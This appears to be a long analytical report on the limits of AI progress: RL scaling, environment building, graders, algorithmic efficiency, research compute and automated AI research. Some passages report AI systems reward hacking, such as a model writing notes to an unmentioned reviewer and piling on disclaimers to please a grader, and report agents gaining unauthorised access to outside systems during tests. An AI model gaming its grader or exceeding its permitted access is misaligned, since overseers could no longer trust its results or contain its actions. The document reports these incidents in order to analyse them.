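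*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026) is the main reply to Ord. Epoch AI agrees that longer reasoning has often been a cheaper way to improve results than more RL. But it considers the 10,000-fold figure weak, because it comes from a few points on charts whose details OpenAI has not disclosed. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was such a small part of the cost. Khatri and colleagues found that the pass rate climbed more than twice as steeply with ScaleRL as with the method DeepSeek had used. If frontier developers doubled their slope in the same way, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold. Epoch AI cautions that this comparison comes from much smaller runs than those for o1 or o3.

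Epoch AI adds that developers have put much of their effort since o3 into applying RL to new kinds of task, which a score on one mathematics competition can't show. The slope also depends on the starting model. Khatri and colleagues' larger model needed far less RL to outperform the smaller one, so better pretraining makes RL more productive.

Progress did not slow in 2026. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR found Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace on well-specified tasks. The faster pace doesn't refute Ord, who had expected another jump or two in reasoning after GPT-5 as developers increased RL another 10 or 100 times, and it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from RL. The objection about slopes may well be right, since methods have improved a great deal since o1. But a different slope wouldn't change the table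 above. RL can no longer be increased cheaply, and from now on it has to grow with the whole budget.

### Building enough tasks

An RL environment consists of a task, the software in which the model works on it, and a grader. For a mathematics problem, developers need little more than a question and an answer. For a programming task, they need a working copy of a software project, the tools a programmer would use, and tests that pass only if the model has solved the problem.

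Training also uses up tasks. Khatri and colleagues trained on 48 problems per step, so one pass through their collection of about 52,000 took only about 1,100 steps, and they went through it several times. They permanently removed problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time, which raised the ceiling on its performance. As a model improves, more of its old tasks become useless, and the replacements have to be harder and usually take longer to build.

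Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026 the company was producing reinforcement learning environments faster than it could check them. An automated system reviewed every environment, but a person had to judge each one it flagged, and faults came in faster than staff could fix them. Some environments could be solved only by cheating, and others were broken. In some runs Anthropic had also accidentally graded the model's private reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

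In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its RL environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and put them back only after repairing them. Even then, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Developers can generate tasks automatically, but the number of good environments can't grow as fast as the number of chips as long as people have to settle the doubtful cases.

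### Grading and cheating

Most published RL results come from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Work such as a legal opinion or a research plan has no answer key, so developers usually train another model to predict which answers people would prefer, or have a model grade answers against a written list of criteria.

A grader of this kind is only an approximation, and RL trains models to exploit its mistakes. In 2022 Leo Gao and two colleagues at OpenAI measured this effect, using one large model in place of human judges. They trained smaller graders to predict the large model's scores, then trained other models to score highly with those graders. The smaller graders' scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose only at first and then fell. More training against an imperfect grader can make a model worse at the real task. This is probably one reason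 recent gains have been much clearer on work that a computer can check.

A model is reward hacking when it earns a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. In February 2026 Anthropic saw signs of this while training its model Mythos Preview. The model addressed notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it added many disclaimers to satisfy a grader meant to reward honesty. Anthropic threw away three days of training, changed the environments and continued from an earlier checkpoint.

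Cheating in training can also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model took harmful actions to get a better score, to a greater degree than the original model or Anthropic's public models. Anthropic does not think cheating is the only cause of such behaviour. In a later account of its 2026 security incidents, Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. A developer that expands RL therefore has to expand its checking too.

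### Long attempts and stale samples

In the simplest form of RL, a training step can't finish until the slowest attempt does. If most attempts end after 4,000 tokens and one continues to 12,000, most of the chips are idle for two thirds of the time spent generating attempts. Developers can cut off long attempts, but Khatri and colleagues found that a higher length limit raises the ceiling on the model's performance.

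Their solution was to divide the chips into generators, which write attempts, and trainers, which update the model. The generators run continuously and switch to the new parameters whenever the trainers finish an update, even in the middle of an attempt. This removes most of the idle time, and the model approaches about the same ceiling much faster.

The drawback is that the trainers learn from stale samples, meaning attempts that an older version of the model partly wrote. The software corrects for this by weighting each token:

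weight = probability under the current model / probability under the model that wrote it

If the old version gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current one gives it 0.3, the weight is 1.5. Very large weights would make training unstable, so the software caps them. Khatri and colleagues got the best results when they let the trainers run up to eight updates ahead of the generators.

Generators and trainers run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same model, and even small differences distort the weights. This is why using 32-bit numbers in the last layer raised the ceiling of the basic method so much.

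Staleness will matter more as tasks get longer. At 100 tokens per second, a model would take 2.8 hours to write a million-token attempt. Khatri and colleagues' longest run had about 7,400 steps. If every step had to wait for fresh million-token attempts, a run of that length would take 2.3 years. If it could use attempts up to eight updates old, it could take as little as three and a half months. More chips wouldn't shorten the run, because a model writes each attempt one token at a time. Developers can shorten it with faster chips or with fewer, larger steps. They could also grade parts of an attempt before it ends, if they can reliably tell whether it is going well.

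### The cost of longer reasoning

Much of what a model gains from RL appears only when it reasons at length. Ord compares Claude Sonnet 3.6, an Anthropic model that answered directly, with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that was probably built from it. When their answers were the same length, Sonnet 3.7 was only somewhat better. Most of its improvement came from using about 30 times as many tokens. Those extra tokens add to the cost of every task, while the developer pays for training only once.

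Epoch AI accepts this but argues that the burden is temporary, because the price of any given level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that the price of a given level of ability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a 30-fold increase in the cost of a task disappears in one and a half to two years.

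Prices have fallen partly because developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, write more efficient software, teach models to reason more briefly and buy better chips. Small models trained by imitation tend to do especially well on benchmarks but can be less dependable elsewhere, so the true rate of decline may be lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen very fast, but that much of the progress at the frontier had required more expensive models. Both can be true because the falling price is for work that models could already do, whereas progress at the frontier means setting new records.

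The cost of a single task has risen partly because the tasks are larger. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, separates this from using more reasoning on the same task. It concludes that most recent progress probably did not come from an unsustainable rise in inference. People also charge more for longer tasks. Redwood calculates that models do tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as models have improved. Even if failed attempts doubled the share, the model would be much cheaper than a person, although someone would still have to check which attempts failed.

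The more immediate problem is the supply of chips. Epoch AI expects there to be too few chips for agents that work with very long inputs, which would raise the price of the best models and push ordinary users towards smaller ones. RL competes for the same chips, because much of an RL run is inference.

### Containment and the pauses of 2026

When a model can run code or use a network during RL, the developer has to isolate the run from outside systems and monitor the model. In 2026 this became a significant burden. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, also during tests. Both companies then paused some of their training, and Fortune (2026) reports that both named their RL environments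 as a source of the problem.

| Time | Developer | What it stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | OpenAI | RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | More than two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | RL in higher-risk environments | Several weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | RL and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
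| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports when the largest run restarted and that some smaller experiments were still waiting. Anthropic had resumed most of its RL by the end of August, but kept some environments closed until staff could review them. Earlier in the year, it had also moved about 150 product engineers and some researchers to security and related work.

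OpenAI's September pause followed another incident, in which a research model gained limited internet access. When the company announced the pause, it said it expected to pause again as AI develops (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Training resumed after 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*), without internet access (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

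Anthropic's delay is different because no incident caused it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced it on 30 November in an essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend, and to protect its parameters from theft. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build the next one, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days.

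These delays are short compared with the pace of the field. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of about 1.2 in six weeks and about 1.12 in 25 days, the combined length of OpenAI's pauses of two weeks and 11 days. If the time horizon doubles every four months, six weeks is about a third of the doubling time. A developer that lost six weeks every year and never made up the time would still increase its compute about fourfold a year. In practice it would lose less, because new chips keep arriving and other work continues during a pause.

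Monitoring uses compute continuously, and OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers. If a developer's compute grows fivefold a year, about six weeks of growth makes up for a 20% increase in compute use. After that, the compute available for other work grows as fast as before unless monitoring takes a larger share.

How much a pause delays the frontier depends on what competitors do. Amodei notes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so when one stops for a few weeks, another can release the next advance almost on time. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back some of their RL, which left fewer competitors to make up for the delay.

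## Finding better training methods

A developer that can't get more chips or more text can still improve its models by training them more efficiently. Better methods appear to be the largest source of growth in effective compute, and they are also the hardest to measure. They include new network designs, better rules for adjusting the parameters and better choices of training data, and the usual estimates don't separate their effects.

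### How fast methods improve

The simplest way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to train an old model and a new one to the same standard and compare the compute. Hernandez and Brown did this with image classifiers in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, while Moore's law improved hardware about 11-fold over the same period. The sixteen-month halving time comes from this study.

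Retraining every old language model would cost too much, so most later estimates fit a formula to models that other people have already trained. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known losses on standard texts. They took the Chinchilla formula and let each parameter and each token become more valuable every year:

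effective parameters = N × e^(a × years)

effective tokens = D × e^(b × years)

They then chose the values of a and b that best fit the losses. If both quantities grow 1.7-fold a year, effective compute grows about threefold, which is roughly what they found. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Growth in compute still improved language models more than better methods did.

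Loss on standard texts doesn't show what RL and other later training add. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark scores instead. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using the method behind the ECI, and fitted:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the capability a developer gains from more compute with unchanged methods, and b rises as methods improve. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share methods and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

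Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in it greatly change the estimated rate. The estimate is 4x a year based on the Llama 2 models and 20x a year based on the Llama 3.1 models. Including the statistical uncertainty in each widens the range to between 1x and 50x a year.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a simpler method. For each of a dozen scores on a benchmark index, Scher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and drew a trend line through them. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

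| Study | Models | Measure of performance | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Accuracy on ImageNet | 1.7 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, 2012–2023 | Loss on standard texts | 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Language models, mostly recent | 38 benchmarks combined | 6 times |
| Scher | Language models, 2023–2025 | Average of 10 benchmarks | 16 to 60 times |

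The last figure is so much higher mainly because it measures catch-up, or how little compute it takes to repeat what a frontier model has already done. A follower knows that the goal is possible and can train on the leading model's answers, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher model's ability and took 3% as much compute to train. A developer trying to set a new record has no better model to copy. Later models are also more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models move some of the compute from training to inference, where Scher's method doesn't count it.

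Drawing lines through a few models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A line through these two models implies that training efficiency improves by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, a year. Scher's own lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. When a commenter suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result, Scher removed them. The average fell to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold.

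The more elaborate formulas have a different weakness. Developers with the most compute often have the best methods too, so a formula can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. Parker Whitfill of MIT has argued that correcting for this might cut the 2024 estimate by about a factor of ten.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author worked on the 2024 study, concedes that this criticism may be devastating. Its best guess is that training efficiency, including gains from RL and other later training, improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. If training compute grows fourfold a year, effective compute could then be growing 8-fold to 200-fold a year. As a check, the post compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that took about the same compute to train. The newer model's better exam score implies a 2-fold to 5-fold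 improvement a year. Very different methods all indicate rapid progress, which would be hard to explain if there had been none, but the evidence doesn't support an exact figure.

### Where the gains came from

The 2024 estimate implies that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions caused this gain.

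The researchers began with ablation experiments, replacing one part of a modern model with its older equivalent and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern parts reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The largest change in design was the switch from LSTMs, which read text one word at a time, to transformers, the basis of today's language models. All the tested changes together, including this one, made a small model 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would give a factor of 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap.

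Published estimates for changes they did not test, such as mixture-of-experts designs and cleaner data, raise the total to about 76. This leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

Much of the missing gain seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and found that an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The gap widens because the transformer's loss falls more steeply. Suppose reducible loss falls as C^-p with the old method and as C^-q with the new one, where q is larger. To match a new model trained with compute C, the old method needs an amount proportional to C^(q/p), so:

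efficiency gain ∝ C^(q/p − 1)

In the study's extrapolation, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by 63% a year if compute grows 4.1-fold a year. The advantage is therefore proportional to compute raised to the power of about 0.35, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.2.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
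| Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data | 3.7 times |
| Everything else in the study | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,400 times |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes make up 88% of the total. The total is still short of 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5, and better data may explain part of that gap.

Genewein and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view, that many small changes mattered more than a few breakthroughs. Gundlach and colleagues' exact shares are too uncertain to settle the disagreement, because they trained models of at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated the curves across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better. But the gap between transformers and LSTMs was already widening within the range they tested. Similarly, a survey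 of more than 100 families of algorithms in other kinds of software, cited in the 2024 study, found that better algorithms mattered more on larger problems.

Data is the other main candidate explanation for the efficiency gains. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI doubts that the visible design changes explain so large a gain, and thinks most of it may come from filtered and synthetic data. It points to developers' spending on data, which brought one supplier, Surge AI, more than $1 billion in revenue. Models also improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by a method that helps only at large scale.

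The source of the gains matters because forecasts usually treat methods and compute as separate. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, for example, assumes that half of recent AI progress came from each. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of the progress credited to new methods came from running one old invention on larger and larger clusters. A mixture-of-experts transformer's efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows exponentially as compute grows, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about a factor of two.

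Slower growth in compute would then slow the apparent progress in methods too. With the exponent of 0.35, the transformer's advantage grows about 1.7-fold a year when compute grows fivefold. If spending levelled off and compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, as in Nesov's forecast for the years after 2028, the advantage would grow by 12% a year. Unless researchers made up the difference with new methods or better data, effective compute would grow more slowly than if methods kept improving at their old rate.

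### From an idea to a frontier run

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. A change in training method usually has to go through this cycle several times, at increasing scale:

1. Researchers train a small model with the change and another without it, and compare the losses.
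2. If the change helps, they repeat the test at several sizes, fit a scaling law to each method and extend both curves to the size of the planned run.
3. They test the most promising changes in larger runs, which Epoch AI calls derisking runs.
4. They combine the changes that survive and check that these still help together and run reliably on the full cluster.

A small test can lead a team to reject a method that would work better at larger scale. Suppose reducible loss falls with training compute C as C^-0.154 for the old method, the Chinchilla rate, and as C^-0.17 for a new one, but the new method's reducible loss is 5% higher in the small test. The new method catches up at 21 times that test's compute. At 10,000 times, its reducible loss is 9% lower, and the old method would need 1.9 times as much compute to match it.

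Fitting a curve helps only if the fit is accurate. An error of 0.01 in the exponent changes the estimated efficiency by a factor of about 1.8 when the curve is extrapolated over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. Most of the changes tested in the ablation experiments had a smaller effect on efficiency than that.

Some methods help large models but do little for small ones. Epoch AI points out that training with human feedback and training models to reason would probably have been a waste of time on GPT-2, but became important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's gain at 10 to 50 times at large scale, and reports that methods of this kind brought little benefit or even made models worse in small tests.

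More often, developers have the opposite problem. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Even a scaling law can fail this way. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded from small models that developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models rather than on more data. They had not counted all the parameters, and they had used the same warm-up period, in which training starts gently, for every model size. Their rule and Chinchilla's give similar efficiency at the sizes they tested, but the difference grows at larger sizes. The Chinchilla team published the correction two years later.

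Poor tuning can also hide a good method. Researchers long believed that Adam, the usual rule for updating a transformer's parameters, was much better than an older, simpler rule. A 2025 study found that with the right settings, the older rule performed nearly as well as Adam. Each new method needs its own settings, so a fair comparison takes many training runs.

Chipmakers had the advantage that a university laboratory could build a few transistors with a new shape long before a factory could make billions of them. The Berkeley group did this with FinFETs more than ten years before Intel sold any, and those few transistors were enough to show whether the gate could control the channel. AI researchers can't build a small piece of a future frontier model in this way, so they have to infer its behaviour from smaller models.

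### What experiments cost

Most of the computing power that developers spend on research never goes into a model they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies:

| Company | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
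| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, disclosed their spending when they went public. OpenAI's total comes from press reports. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from each model's training compute and the rental price of chips. The rest of the money paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released, but outsiders can't tell how much was spent on each.

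These shares are rough estimates. A single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and without it the company's share falls to about 12%. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than long training runs do, so they account for a smaller share of the operations performed than of the spending. But the final runs would be a small part of OpenAI's total even if the estimate were off by a factor of two or three.

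A company behind the frontier should be able to skip many of these experiments by copying what worked. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this idea, especially since Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show a pattern.

Experiments need more compute as frontier models grow. If a useful test takes a hundredth of the final run's compute, a final run five times as large requires tests five times as large. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* cites a projected rise in OpenAI's spending on research compute from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If a dollar bought 1.3 times as much computing power as the year before, this would buy 2.3 times as much compute. If OpenAI's largest run had grown fivefold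 that year, the company could have run fewer than half as many such tests as in 2024. But GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so OpenAI could run more tests.

The budget has since grown faster. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. That figure includes compute for serving customers, so it doesn't show how much is left for research.

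### Research productivity in AI

The law of motion for Moore's law can also describe training methods, with A as algorithmic efficiency and S as research effort. The ratio λ/β is again the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. For chips, the ratio was about 5.

Published estimates of the ratio for AI software fall on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI. That threshold matters for whether AI systems that do their own research could keep accelerating. The estimates depend on the assumption, taken from the 2024 study, that efficiency triples each year. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues that found a ratio above 1 possible, and describes that study's evidence as imperfect and mixed.

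A ratio near 1 would mean that training methods are harder to improve than chips were. If research effort grew 7% a year, as it did in chips, algorithmic efficiency would also grow only about 7% a year. To triple efficiency every year, developers would have to triple their research effort every year. AI methods could therefore be improving much faster than chips did simply because research effort is growing much faster.

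The available figures suggest that research effort is growing faster in AI than it did in chips. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose 80% in one year, while research effort on chips took nearly nine years to rise that much. But the OpenAI figure covers one company for one year and isn't adjusted for wages, whereas the chip figure covers a whole industry over four decades.

Growth in research staff is harder to measure. Whitfill and Wu used total headcounts from the data company PitchBook, which don't separate researchers from sales and operations staff, so they assumed that researchers' share of the total stayed constant. That share may well have changed once the companies began selling products.

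The measure of efficiency is an even larger source of uncertainty. If all research effort grew at OpenAI's 80%, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would imply a ratio of about 1.9, and a tenfold gain would imply 3.9. But if research produced only the 2.6-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to changes other than the transformer and the Chinchilla balance, efficiency would have grown about 9% a year over eleven years, for a ratio of 0.15. This last figure understates the results of research, since researchers also discovered the transformer and the Chinchilla balance, but it shows how much the ratio depends on separating the results of research from the results of scale.

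Epoch AI considers two corrections to the ratio and isn't sure which is larger. Replacing the threefold estimate with its own tenfold guess roughly doubles the ratio, while attributing some of the gain to larger training runs lowers it. The estimates also rest on a short record with hardly any data on reinforcement learning.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

If chips become scarce, a developer could try to make up for them with more or better researchers. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. It measures how strongly a company shifts from one to the other when their relative price changes. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to researchers:

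- With an elasticity of 2, the company uses four times as much compute per researcher.
- With an elasticity of 0.5, it uses only 1.4 times as much, because extra compute is of little use without people.

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is above 1, the two are substitutes, and more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits research output. Suppose both start with equal weight and a company gets 100 times as many researchers but no more compute. Under the standard formula, its research output rises about 30-fold if the elasticity is 2, but less than twofold if it is 0.5.

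Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared the ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of compute, using two versions of their model. The first treats all research compute alike and gives an elasticity of 2.58, so researchers could replace compute quite easily. The second measures compute by how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest model, and gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

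The two versions disagree because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier-sized experiments became more expensive. As the price of an operation fell, companies bought far more compute per employee, as they would if compute and labor were substitutes. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that they had no good replacement.

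The second estimate depends heavily on the assumption that research compute was a third of training compute for every company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they based this ratio on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, even though they wanted to measure the effect of that number. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. The ratio of one third is also doubtful, because Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI in the same year put spending outside the final training runs at about nine times the cost of those runs. The two sources may separate research from training differently.

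Some argue that researchers can overcome a shortage of compute by choosing experiments more carefully and learning more from small ones. Whitfill and Wu's second version accounts for how large an experiment must be, relative to a frontier run, to be informative enough, and assumes that this ratio stays fixed. If a run at a thousandth of frontier size is informative enough, the compute for one frontier run is enough for a thousand experiments. If better researchers could learn the same thing from a run a tenth as large, they could run ten times as many experiments on the same chips. Methods whose value appears only at scale are the hardest to study with small experiments.

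Epoch AI replies that even if researchers could identify the right method without a large test, a method whose benefit appears at scale would still need a large final run to deliver it. It adds that better data and RL environments may depend less on scale, and that researchers might find many small improvements or one that works well at current sizes. It expects such improvements to be hard to find, since otherwise somebody would probably have found them already, but doesn't rule them out.

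Newer economic models have not resolved the disagreement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats labour, experiments, inference and training as separate bottlenecks, any of which could weaken the effect of better AI on research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, and acknowledges that this is an important restriction. Epoch AI suggests directly studying how progress changes when researchers are short of compute, which would be more informative than fitting another formula to four companies' past budgets.

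## Using AI systems to do the research

An AI developer that is short of researchers can give some of the research to its own models. Each better model then adds to the research effort behind the next one, which might offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The chip industry has had a similar loop for fifty years, because engineers used software running on each generation of computers to design the next.

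### Computers that helped design computers

Intel's engineers drew the 2,300 transistors of the 4004 by hand and cut the patterns for its masks out of plastic film. The Apple M3 has about 11 million times as many transistors, too many to draw by hand. Software took over in stages. SPICE, a Berkeley program of the early 1970s, calculated the voltages and currents in a circuit, so engineers could test a design before manufacturing it. By the mid-1980s Intel was using a program to place and connect part of the logic in the 386. A few years later, engineers could describe what a circuit should do in something like a programming language, and software would convert that description into transistors.

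Modern chips could not exist without these tools, but the tools never led to runaway progress. Much of the difficulty was in manufacturing, where better design software helped little. For example, faster computers could not make tin plasma emit more extreme ultraviolet light or allow a factory to be built in six months.

Design work also grew as computers improved. Each extra bit of storage doubles the number of states a chip can be in, so engineers checking a design can test only a tiny fraction of them, however fast their computers are. In the late 1990s SEMATECH, the American industry's research consortium, estimated that the number of transistors per chip was growing by 58% a year, while the number one designer could handle was growing by 21%. A team that designed everything from scratch would have had to grow by 31% a year to keep up. Companies avoided this by reusing old circuits and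 filling more of each chip with memory, which repeats the same cell millions of times.

The 18-fold rise in research effort that Bloom and colleagues found already includes the help from computers, since it counts spending on tools as well as people. Better computers offset only part of the rising cost of research, so each doubling of the transistor count still took about 15% more effort than the one before.

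### When a loop can sustain itself

For AI progress to keep accelerating with no more staff, chips or money, each gain in capability must increase research output by a larger factor than it increases the research needed for the next gain. Suppose that λ and β in the law of motion are both 1, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. If a better model raises the output of the same staff and chips by 41%, that is half a doubling (1.41 × 1.41 ≈ 2), so it provides half of the increase needed.

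| Each doubling of efficiency raises research output by | Share of the extra cost repaid | Time for the next doubling, if nothing else grows | Pace of progress, if staff and chips keep growing as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 25% | 1.7 times as long | 1.3 times as fast |
| 41% | 50% | 1.4 times as long | Twice as fast |
| 100% | 100% | The same | Keeps rising |
| 183% | 150% | 0.7 times as long | Keeps rising |

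The last column follows from a simple sum. If each gain repays half the cost of the next, one unit of progress from outside the loop leads to another half, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two. In general:

pace = pace without the loop / (1 − share repaid)

Even if AI permanently doubled the pace of progress, progress would therefore still slow down as soon as the developer stopped adding people and chips. In the bottom row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into 3.4 times the length of the first. Some shortage would stop that long before, but this acceleration is why people worry about a feedback loop in which each improvement speeds up research by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of the next.

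There are published figures for only a few of the ways AI systems help improve AI. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, found a faster version of a routine used in training Gemini. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it sped up the training of its own underlying model, but it cut the training time by only 1%.

### What developers measure

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index is partly a self-assessment. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

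The share of work that a model leads is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, a project would finish in 74% of the time, or about 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with work that people lead would raise that figure, while the time people spend checking Claude's work would lower it.

The result also depends on how a company defines automation. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes an August 2025 survey in which 132 Anthropic engineers said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks, mostly tedious ones. Six months later the index put Claude's share of research below 1%. Both figures can be right, since an engineer can delegate many small tasks while still deciding what the project needs.

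OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. By OpenAI's own measurements, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

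Anthropic also tests how well its models can stand in for its researchers. Model 2, an unreleased model from July 2026, scored 62.8%, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mythos Preview had scored 54.8% and the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, so the score does not rise with every new model.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but cautioned that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, analyzed what this increase might mean for research, though some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis.

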